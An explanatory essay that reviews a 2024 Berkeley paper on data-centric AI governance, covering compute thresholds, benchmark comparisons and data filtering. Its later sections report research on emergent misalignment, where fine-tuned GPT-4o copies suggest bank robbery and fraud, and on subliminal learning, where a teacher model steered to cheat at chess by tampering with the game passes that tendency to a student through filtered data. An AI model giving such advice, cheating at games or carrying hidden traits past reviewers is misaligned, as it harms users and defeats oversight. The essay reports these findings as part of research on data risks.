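# Ritwik Gupta and coauthors on data-centric AI governance

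## The 2024 paper and the rules it criticises

Data-centric AI governance is an approach to regulating artificial intelligence in which rules and tests cover the data a model learns from or works with, as well as the model itself. It is a reaction to the first rules for advanced AI, which mostly select models for oversight by their size or the amount of computation used to train them. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argued that such rules overlook data, which is half of what makes a model capable.

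The paper has eight authors, all at the University of California, Berkeley: Ritwik Gupta, Leah Walker, Rodolfo Corona, Stephanie Fu, Suzanne Petryk, Janet Napolitano (a former US secretary of homeland security), Trevor Darrell and Andrew W. Reddie. Gupta and colleagues posted it on 25 September 2024 and presented it as the first paper of a Frontier Data Initiative. Policy and technical papers were to follow, with the technical ones covering benchmarking datasets, auditing data and "data forward" red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do).

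Gupta works on computer vision for chaotic settings such as disaster zones, and in 2024 he was also technical director for autonomy at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and an adviser to the FBI, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Exploring Data-Centric AI Governance with Ritwik Gupta* (2024). He received his doctorate from Berkeley in 2025 and is now an assistant professor at the University of Maryland, with a start date of July 2026 according to the university's *Ritwik Gupta* page.

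*Data-Centric Governance* (McGregor and Hostetler, 2023) had already used the name for a different practice, checking AI systems against requirements such as fairness by running them on evaluation datasets.

### Parameters, training and compute

A current AI model is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. During training, a program feeds the model a piece of data, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. For a language model, the data comes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the right answer is usually the next token in the text. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because nobody has to label the data by hand.

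In pre-training, the first and usually by far the longest stage, the developer trains the model on a huge and varied collection of text or images. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as medical questions or examples of following instructions.

Both stages consist of arithmetic, and one arithmetic step on decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, which is the speed of a machine. The thresholds for models in the rules below count the total.)

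There is a simple estimate of this total for ordinary language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give it as

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. Training it takes about 6 × (1.7 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. To reach 10^25 FLOP, its developer would have to multiply the parameters or the tokens by about 27.

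A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one if it is trained on much more text. Another of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A third has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The smaller model used nearly twice as much compute as the larger one, which has six times as many parameters.

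A compute threshold already depends on how much data a model is trained on, but not on what that data contains. Gupta and colleagues give the extreme example of a model with trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare, which might never be able to reason about chemical weapons, however much compute went into it. They define "data" as any information that a model receives in training or in use, including documents that a user gives to the finished model, which add nothing to training compute.

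### The table of definitions

Four terms recur in the rules and the writing behind them. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford introduced "foundation model" in 2021, for models that learn by self-supervision from large datasets and then show abilities they weren't directly trained for. Markus Anderljung and colleagues introduced "frontier model" in 2023, for the most advanced of these. The White House used "dual-use foundation models" in its executive order of October 2023, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 uses "general-purpose AI models".

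Gupta and colleagues compare the terms and numbers in those four documents with those in three others: a September 2023 RAND Corporation report by Jeff Alstott, an April 2024 letter from Mitt Romney and three other US senators, and SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener.

| Document | Terms | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | foundation | none | none |
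| Anderljung and colleagues | foundation, frontier | over 10^26 | none |
| Alstott | frontier | over 10^26 | none |
| US executive order | foundation, dual-use | over 10^26 | over 10 billion |
| Romney and colleagues | frontier, general purpose | over 10^26 | none |
| EU AI Act | general purpose | over 10^25 | over 1 billion |
| California SB 1047 | frontier | over 10^25 / 10^26 | none |

The table is useful, but it oversimplifies the three legal texts. The numbers don't work quite like a single pass-or-fail test for a model in any of the three, though a reader could easily interpret each row that way.

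Under the executive order's definition, a dual-use foundation model has "at least tens of billions of parameters" (Federal Register, 2023), which is vaguer than the table's 10 billion and arguably higher. Size is only one of several conditions. The model must also be trained on "broad data", which is not the same as large data, although the table ticks the large-data column for the order. It must generally use self-supervision, suit a wide range of contexts, and either perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples of such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and finding software vulnerabilities automatically. A model with a hundred billion parameters fell outside the definition if it had no prospect of such skills.

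The 10^26 figure appears in a later section of the order, not in that definition, as a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce could set proper technical conditions. Companies had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their training activities, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red teaming. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The paper's table omits this lower threshold, which is a pity because it depends on the content of the data. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.

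In the AI Act the two numbers belong to different questions. The billion parameters come from recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which the European Commission quotes in its guidance. Models of at least that size, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, "should be considered to display significant generality". That bears on whether a model is general-purpose in the first place, and so on whether its provider owes documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. It has nothing to do with whether the model is especially dangerous. (In 2025 the Commission turned the billion parameters into an indicative 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, images or video.)

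Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model above the 10^25 threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and counts as one with systemic risk. Its provider then faces heavier duties, such as model evaluations and incident reporting. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Parameters appear again among the criteria for designation in the Act's Annex XIII, but without a figure. The next item on the list, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, is "the quality or size of the data set", so European lawmakers did consider data, though they set no figure for it either.

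California's row is the least exact. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", although its title uses "frontier". A covered model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train. The lower figure is actually 3 × 10^25, and it applied only to someone who fine-tuned a model that was already covered, at a cost of over $10 million. The bill did not apply to a new model trained from scratch with 3 × 10^25 operations. Nobody had to comply with the bill, because the governor vetoed it. The veto was before the state senate by 29 September 2024, four days after the paper came out, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

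### Three objections

Gupta and his coauthors first object that the definitions disagree. They expect confusion when a company's model is covered by the rules in France but not in the United States. This could happen with two of the nine models for which they give a compute estimate, because GPT-4, at about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Gemini 1.5, at about 5 × 10^25, fall between the European and American compute thresholds. They add that documents referring to "large" amounts of data never specify how large, so a company could argue that the rules don't apply to it. Of the four terms, they would rather keep "general purpose", because it describes what a model is good for, whereas the meaning of "frontier" changes with every new release.

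The legal texts support only some of the paper's criticisms. There was a tenfold gap between the European and American compute thresholds, and recital 98 does leave "large" undefined. But every American document in the table that sets a compute threshold uses 10^26 as its main one, so the disagreement over compute is between the EU and everyone else. The parameter counts serve different purposes more than they conflict.

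Gupta and coauthors doubt the usefulness of the American threshold partly because no model on their list reached it. That is not obviously a fault. In California, at least, legislators intended it. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for them by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill's target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". One can object to that target because, as Gupta and coauthors point out, people had already put existing models to malicious use. But that objection is about which harms to regulate, and better definitions would not settle it.

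They also object that a fixed threshold will let through increasingly capable models over time. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance out of fewer parameters and operations, and they have strong financial reasons to continue. All three sets of drafters anticipated this to some extent. The executive order told the Secretary of Commerce to update the conditions regularly, SB 1047 made a state agency responsible for the number from 2027, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary, with "algorithmic improvements" as one of the stated reasons. The objection therefore depends on whether efficiency improves faster than officials can revise the thresholds.

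Gupta and coauthors argue that a small model trained on the right data can match a far larger one in a narrow field, and that some narrow fields are dangerous. A threshold based on size or compute will miss such a model and may burden a large, harmless one. Their main example is a pair of image models.

This seems to me the objection that carries the paper, if one may put it so baldly of a paper with three.

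Legislators could resolve conflicting definitions by agreeing on one, and respond to falling costs by revising the threshold more often. Neither step would require examining a dataset. A regulator needs to know what the data is only if data can make a small model dangerous.

### Added to the rules, or in place of them?

The authors could have been clearer about how much of the existing approach they want to keep. In their conclusion they propose "expanding model-based regulations to focus additionally on their paired data", and earlier they insist that parameters and data "must be bundled". Elsewhere they call model size a red herring, recommend an approach that "prioritizes data content and quality filtration over model size and computation", and write that "AI governance can be achieved without the need for new regulatory frameworks". Someone who read only the latter passages would think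 they wanted to drop rules about models and regulate data instead.

The additive reading fits the paper better. The authors think a model probably needs some minimum size before better data improves it much. In the evaluation scheme they sketch, a developer whose model is found to be risky can either prune the training data or cut the number of parameters, so size is still something to control.

The remark about needing no new frameworks also has a narrower context than it first appears to, because it follows a list of material that existing law already restricts: personal information, child sexual abuse material and classified content. Keeping such material out of a dataset makes retrieval, the authors' term for a model giving the material back, much less likely. They also worry about derivation, in which a model combines harmless pieces of data into something sensitive. Laws on forbidden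 data don't cover derivation, because none of the pieces is forbidden, so a regulator would still have to examine what the model can do.

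## Whether model size and training compute track capability

Gupta and colleagues accept that bigger models trained with more compute tend to do better. They cite research on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs that predict how a family of models will improve as its developers add parameters, data and compute. But they deny that the correlation is strict, and their evidence is a handful of models that do unusually well for their size or cost. They also write that the FLOP thresholds "have no basis in outcomes or technical reality", a much stronger claim that is hard to reconcile with the scaling laws.

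A few exceptions refute a strict correlation between capability and model size or training compute. But regulators don't need a strict correlation, so it matters more whether the exceptions are the kind of model that legislators want a threshold to identify.

### Outlining objects in photographs

The main example uses RefCOCO, a test in which a model receives a photograph and a short description, such as "the man on the left", and must mark the pixels of the object described. UniLSeg, from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, has 170 million parameters and scores 81.7. Google's PaliGemma has 3 billion, nearly 18 times as many, and scores 73.4. The gap is 8.3 points, although the caption to the paper's chart gives it as 9.4.

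Gupta and colleagues present the PaliGemma and UniLSeg scores as mean intersection over union. Intersection over union is the number of pixels inside both the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the number inside either. PaliGemma's developers use the mean version, which averages this ratio over the test images. UniLSeg's developers report the overall version in *Universal Segmentation at Arbitrary Granularity with Language Instruction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). They add up the intersections and the unions across all the images before dividing. This gives large objects more weight, as *Early Semantic Grounding in Image Editing Models for Zero-Shot Referring Image Segmentation* (2026) explains. If the intersection and union are 900 and 1,000 pixels for a large object in one image, and 10 and 100 for a small object in another, the mean score is 50% and the overall score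 is 83%. The two published scores are therefore not directly comparable, and the true gap could be wider or narrower.

The 73.4 also seems to belong to the weakest version of PaliGemma. The developers' report, *PaliGemma* (2024), gives results at three image resolutions. On RefCOCO's two test sets, the model scored 75.7 and 70.7 at the lowest resolution, and 78.7 and 73.9 at the highest. UniLSeg scored 83.2 and 79.9 on the same sets, so it still leads the highest-resolution version by about 4.5 and 6 points, ignoring the difference in metrics.

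So a much smaller model probably does beat PaliGemma at this task, but it is less clear that data is the reason. Liu and colleagues trained UniLSeg only to outline things in images, partly on RefCOCO itself. PaliGemma's developers built a general base model and fine-tuned copies of it for more than 30 tasks, including captioning photographs and answering questions about charts and videos. A specialist's win at one of those tasks is weak evidence that small models can match large ones across all of them.

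Design also mattered. Adding three components for combining the text with the image raised a stripped-down UniLSeg's score on RefCOCO from 48.7 to 77.6. Data had a smaller effect. When Liu and colleagues expanded the automatically labelled part of the training data from 3.5 million to 11.5 million images, the score rose from 80.5 to 81.7. That gain may be partly due to compute, because processing more images takes more operations. It was also partly due to other people's large models, which did the labelling.

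Within a single model family, larger models score higher in some cases but not all. In *PaliGemma 2* (2024), a report on the successor models, the best RefCOCO validation score rises from 73.4 with 3 billion parameters to 76.1 with 10 billion. But on RefCOCO+, a variant of the test without words for position, the 28-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 10-billion one at every setting in the validation results. This is a clearer exception than UniLSeg because the two models are closely related.

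### Falling costs on ImageNet

Gupta and colleagues argue that efficiency gains undermine compute thresholds. They cite ImageNet, a test in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They write that researchers raised accuracy from 81.8% to 84.4% in less than a year while cutting the required compute by 42%, from 17.6 to 10.2 billion FLOP.

These figures are for inference compute, the cost of running a finished model on one image. Li, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *MViTv2*, the source of the numbers, measured them on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The laws count training compute, which one can estimate roughly for the newer model. The backward pass roughly triples the cost of each image, and Li and colleagues went through 1.28 million images 300 times:

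3 × (10.2 × 10^9) × (1.28 × 10^6) × 300 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

That is about a millionth of the European threshold. The example also suggests a saving in training, if the developers of the older model went through the images about as many times. It doesn't show whether such savings carry over to a training run a million times larger.

The same results contain better evidence for the importance of data, which Gupta and colleagues don't use. Li and colleagues' "large" model reached 85.3% after training on the usual 1.28 million images. Training it first on a collection of 14.2 million images raised that to 87.5%, with no change in parameters or inference compute. Tripling the parameters after that added only half a point. A parameter threshold would miss the gain from the added data, while a compute threshold would reflect part of it because the extra images required more training operations.

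The next piece of evidence, Pixelfly, does concern training. Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. *Pixelated Butterfly* (2021) introduces a method in which developers fix most of those numbers at zero before training, in a regular pattern that suits the hardware, and add a compact correction to make up for some of the loss. The computer can then skip the zeros. Gupta and colleagues report that this cuts parameters by 68% and training FLOP by 200% on average, but FLOP can't fall by more than 100%. The original figures for the four image models give an average FLOP cut of 65%. The error may come from dividing the saving by the reduced FLOP count instead of the original one, which would give about 187%.

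The 65% cut in training compute hardly changed accuracy, and training ran 1.7 to 2.3 times faster. But the models tested were small. The largest image model had 87 million parameters, and the largest language model, GPT-2 Medium, had 345 million. If the same reduction were possible for the biggest models, a developer could do with 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP what used to take 10^25, and stay well under the European threshold.

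Gains like these strengthen the objection that a fixed threshold lets through better models every year. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) cites more recent examples, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, state-of-the-art language models that Chinese companies trained on chips allowed under American export controls. These examples are less relevant than they look, because export controls limit how powerful a chip can be, whereas a compute threshold counts total operations. A company with weaker chips can reach any total by using more of them for longer.

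### Language models

Gupta and colleagues also plot the scores of leading open language models on MMLU, a broad exam covering the humanities, social sciences and hard sciences, against their parameter counts. The larger models do not always win. The plot leaves out training compute, though, and the authors' own compute estimates show how far it can diverge from size. (The number in a model's name is its parameter count in billions.)

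| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Percentage of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| LVM-3B | 7.6 × 10^21 | 0.08% |
| LWM | 5.6 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 2.5 × 10^23 | 2.5% |
| Qwen-72B | 1.3 × 10^24 | 13% |
| Falcon-180B | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Claude 2 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 39% |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 220% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 500% |

Llama-3-70B is slightly smaller than Qwen-72B but took nearly five times as much compute to train. It also took more compute than Falcon-180B, which has over twice as many parameters. If a model like Llama-3-70B outscores a larger one, that is a problem for regulating by parameter count, though someone who regulates by compute might have expected it.

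Only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 exceed the European threshold, but models were likely to reach the American one soon. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the leading developers would need about six months to get from Gemini 1.5's total to the American threshold of 10^26 operations. This growth weakens the complaint that the American threshold covers no models, but it doesn't answer the complaint about efficiency, because models below the threshold can improve at the same time.

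The paper's last and most useful example is *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 to answer questions from documents. Each training question came with several documents, most or all of them irrelevant, and an example answer that gave step-by-step reasoning and quoted the passage it relied on. Zhang and colleagues then compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, which was given the documents but not fine-tuned.

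| Test | Llama 2 with documents | Llama 2 after RAFT | GPT-3.5 with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (medical research) | 58.8 | 73.3 | 71.6 |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 0.03 | 35.3 | 41.5 |
| Hugging Face (code) | 26.4 | 74.0 | 29.1 |
| Torch Hub (code) | 8.6 | 85.0 | 60.2 |
| TensorFlow Hub (code) | 43.1 | 86.9 | 65.6 |

The small model outscored GPT-3.5 on four tests, though by less than two points on PubMed, and scored lower on HotpotQA, the only test of general knowledge. Some of its improvement was in the form of its answers, since Zhang and colleagues attribute Llama 2's poor initial scores to a style of answering that didn't match the expected answers. A score of 0.03 is very unlikely to mean that the model understood almost nothing. The small model's training also relied on a large model, GPT-4, which wrote the reasoning in the training answers. Without that reasoning,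 the small model scored 68.3 on PubMed, below GPT-3.5.

Even so, this kind of exception should worry regulators. Fine-tuning on a few well-chosen examples made a weak model strong in a narrow field, but it would not have changed model size or training compute much. The number of parameters stayed the same, and Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute of the original training.

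### Small models in military use

None of these benchmarks is about anything dangerous, but some of Gupta's other work is. In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) examined Zhousidun, a dataset of 608 photographs and satellite images of American and allied warships. Someone, probably at ShanghaiTech University, had put it on a public website, apparently by accident. Researchers in this area usually train models to find whole ships, but whoever made Zhousidun drew boxes around the radars and missile launchers.

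The Berkeley team trained YOLOv8, a popular object detector that can run on a small drone, on these images. They measured its mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the right objects and fewer wrong ones. It scored 0.926 on the dataset's own test images but 0.45 on pictures of a simulated destroyer at sea. It found only 26% of the destroyer's components, and 18% when the view was from above, as in a satellite image, though it was usually right when it did report one.

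Gupta and colleagues concluded that the model had "limited targeting capabilities in the real world" and that a military was unlikely to field it. They thought that a few real images and some further training could make it powerful, but they didn't try this. Zhousidun therefore illustrates well how data can give a model its purpose, since there is nothing military about YOLOv8 until someone trains it on labelled radars, but it is poor evidence that 608 images are enough for a weapon. In 2026 Gupta and Reddie wrote that the dataset "was created to train" a model for targeting these components. Gupta and colleagues had been more careful in the earlier paper, where they allowed that the dataset's maker might have been an undergraduate hoping to impress employers.

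Gupta and Reddie's other case is Ukraine. They write that its military makes wide use of models with millions of parameters, running on small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers that are about 14 times less powerful than one of Nvidia's high-end data-centre chips. They describe the models as about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. That is probably an exaggeration, because the European Commission gives an example of a language model with 600 million parameters, which is only hundreds of times larger. But the models are still much smaller than language models, and wide use in a war is more persuasive evidence than a benchmark score, even though Gupta and Reddie don't say how well the models work.

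No plausible compute threshold would cover systems like these, and a rule about datasets might not apply to them either if their developers work for an army.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defend compute thresholds while conceding much of this. They were answering a similar criticism that Sara Hooker made earlier in 2024, but their argument also applies to Gupta and his coauthors. More training compute tends to reduce a model's loss, or prediction error. Lower loss tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk. All three links are imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. As a hypothetical example, if each link were a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, their correlation would be 0.8^3, or about 0.51.

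They would therefore use a threshold only as an initial filter, to pick out general-purpose models to examine more closely. Companies with models above the threshold would notify the regulator and test those models, and the results would largely determine which safety measures they had to take. EU law already uses a threshold this way for websites. A platform with 45 million monthly users has to assess its risks, though nobody assumes that reaching that number is what makes a platform dangerous.

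Compute suits this job because it is a single number that a developer can estimate before training begins, in time to protect the model against theft, for example. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model or the data. A regulator could also inspect a dataset before training, but data quality has no single measure, and the regulator would need access to data that companies keep secret.

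Heim and Koessler also think the threshold is hard to evade, because a company that uses less compute gets a less capable and so less risky model. But this holds only for a given design and training method, and companies are free to switch to something like Pixelfly. Heim and Koessler count such a switch as natural progress, not evasion, and expect progress to be gradual enough for regulators to adjust. They may be right, but the threshold still doesn't cover a capable model trained with less compute, whether or not its developer meant to avoid regulation.

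Fine-tuning is a harder problem for them. They cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the European threshold. Yet they recommend counting only the main run, because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and measuring it again each time would be impractical. They would allow for the improvements when choosing the threshold, and test models in their improved form.

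Those tests can correct only one of the filter's two possible mistakes. If a large model turns out to be harmless, the regulator can relax the requirements, but a dangerous small model never gets tested. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that such models exist and leave them partly to other laws, such as rules on particular uses of AI. Gupta and Reddie "do not claim that compute is irrelevant". The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether those other laws are good enough to deal with dangerous small models.

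## How data creates risk and what the authors propose

Gupta and colleagues expect existing data laws to address many of the harms that a compute threshold misses. They base their proposals on the view that data makes a model dangerous by letting it retrieve sensitive information or derive it from harmless pieces.

### Retrieval

Gupta and colleagues argue that a few harmful documents in a training set can create risk even among billions of ordinary ones. One wrong figure among a million barely changes an average, but large models memorise some of their training data and can repeat it if someone asks in the right way. Researchers have already induced ChatGPT to give out personal details of dozens of people.

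Models memorise unusual items and duplicates more than average ones. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the prediction error on every item. A model can predict most of an ordinary item, such as a bread recipe, from the patterns in thousands of other recipes. Nothing else in the dataset helps to predict a particular person's phone number, so the model can lower its error only by storing the number. Models memorise duplicates because training repeatedly pushes the parameters towards the same text. Adding a billion more recipes does little to make the model forget the phone number, because none of them conflicts with it.

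This argument works for phone numbers and for child sexual abuse material, which is an outlier on the internet. It works less well for dangerous science, because a paper on how a virus spreads between mammals looks much like other virology papers, and a model may learn something general from it without memorising a passage.

Retrieval can also draw on data that a model first receives during use. A user can paste a document into the prompt, or a company can connect the model to its internal database. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches the database for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. A model can also learn a new task from a few worked examples in a prompt, and Gupta and colleagues mention a case in which language models generated large numbers of attack prompts by imitating ones written by people. None of this changes the model's parameters,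 and reading every training document would not reveal it.

### Derivation

An example of derivation is a system that works out how to build a toy rocket by combining concepts from introductory physics and chemistry textbooks, neither of which explains how to build one. A more worrying example in the paper is a model that receives a description of a software vulnerability and writes code to exploit it. The skill comes from training and the description from the user, so inspecting the training data or the user's input alone would not reveal the danger.

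Derived information is harder to check for than retrieved information. An auditor can search a dataset for a phone number, but a model might derive rocket instructions from textbooks that don't contain them. Gupta and colleagues left open how much models could derive. In 2024 they could cite systems that produced Olympiad-level geometry proofs, but also language models whose research ideas lacked variety. Models have since become far better at combining information, which makes derivation a more serious concern.

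The concept is very broad, though. A model derives whenever it infers something new from separate pieces of data, which covers much of what people use models for. A regulator would still have to decide which derivations are dangerous.

### Existing law

The first proposal is to apply the laws that already restrict personal information, child sexual abuse material and classified content. A developer would have to search its datasets for such material and remove it before training.

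This is sensible for retrieval of restricted material, although developers have no public list of classified secrets to search for. It is less suited to derivation, because an image generator trained without abuse material might still combine lawful pictures of children with lawful pornography. The paper claims only that "specific instances" of such material become unlikely. In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) propose extending the main European and Californian privacy laws to synthetic and inferred data. That would help when a model infers somebody's illness from their shopping, but not when it infers a weapon design from textbooks, because privacy law covers information about people.

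### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The second proposal, data filtering, can cover material that is legal but hazardous. A developer would have to decide which topics are too risky, build an automatic filter, run it over billions of documents and accept the loss of some harmless ones. Simple filters check for forbidden web addresses or keywords. Others use a model to classify each item in context. Gupta and colleagues admit these methods are far from perfect and did not test any.

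In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens, and removed text related to biological threats from some of the datasets. Their filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a blocklist. The stricter version removed all flagged documents, which were 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and restored about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

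O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with a multiple-choice test about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at chance level on the second version, and better than chance but worse than the unfiltered model on the first. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not suffer.

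This is stronger evidence for the authors' central claim than the comparisons in their own paper. The filtered and unfiltered models had the same design, the same number of parameters and the same number of training tokens. Each took about

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (550 × 10^9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP

to train. No threshold for size or compute could tell them apart, yet one kind knew much more about dangerous biology than the other.

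The models' ignorance also lasted when O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the relevant science over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, but even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly disabled it.

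The attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker could cheaply run it for longer. They think good data would be harder to get than computing time, since the test and its documents cost more than $200,000 to make. If they are right, controlling specialised datasets would matter more than counting operations, at least for this kind of attack. But they tested fairly weak models on multiple-choice questions, so the result may not apply to stronger models or to practical laboratory work.

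Filtering did not protect against data supplied later. On a set of 1,000 new questions, the filtered models did well when given a passage that contained the answer. Models with circuit breaking resisted this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the passage could read it without the model's help. That is a fair point when a single passage contains the answer, but it is less reassuring when the model has to combine many passages, as in derivation.

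### Behaviour that nobody wrote into the data

Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had trained on data without toxic text, and found that these were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien's team suspects that precise knowledge depends on a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity does not.

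In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and extended it to eight other subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked them 44 test questions.

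The copies trained on wrong answers became harmful, unlike those trained on correct answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) later reported that other models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports datasets gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of prompts outside those subjects, respectively.

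Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its pre-training text, including nasty ones. Strengthening a nasty character is an easy way to make bad advice more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. They found a pattern of internal activity that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned copies behave better.

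So 6,000 examples can change a model's behaviour without changing its size, as Gupta and colleagues would expect. But a filter for hazardous topics would have missed the car advice, because none of it concerns robbery. To catch it, a reviewer would have to check whether each answer was correct. Subtly wrong answers are harder to spot, and they caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

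Dilution can work here, though it fails against memorised phone numbers. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it took 75%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that five of six models trained on equal amounts of harmful advice and ordinary chat showed negligible misalignment, while the sixth misbehaved 18% of the time. The effect is also easy to reverse. Training on 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment in one of Wang and colleagues' models to 0.1%. Even so, the internal pattern strengthened when only 5% of the data was bad, before any test question revealed a problem.

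Checking every answer would not be enough to prevent subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. After removing any reference to the trait, they fine-tuned a student model on the sequences, and it also came to prefer owls. The preference transferred when the two models shared a base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. Other researchers have traced most of the transfer to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), but a human reader would see just another number there.

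In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred a skill rather than a harmless preference such as a fondness for owls. They fine-tuned a teacher to count letters in lists of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated everyday instructions, and removed anything about letters or spelling. A student trained on the answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters. When fine-tuning changed only certain parts of the network in both models, the student reached 59.8% and the teacher 95.2%. A control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%.

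They also steered a teacher model to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, versus 10.9% for the unmodified model. That student learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities as well as the finished text, so the letter-counting result is more relevant to someone who buys or downloads a dataset.

It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. All the student models that Dubiński and colleagues list were trained with LoRA, so their results do not show whether the effect occurs with other methods. But LoRA is popular, so hidden traits would matter even if only models fine-tuned with it could pick them up.

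### Records of where data came from

No one could have detected the preference for owls by reading the numbers, but a record of which model generated them would have been a useful warning. Gupta and colleagues also propose records of this general kind. They want standard documentation of each dataset's content, processing and intended uses. Because developers usually assemble a dataset from many sources, each source would also have a provenance card. Developers would then apply a standard ranking of risky information to each source to get a first estimate of what a model could retrieve or derive from it.

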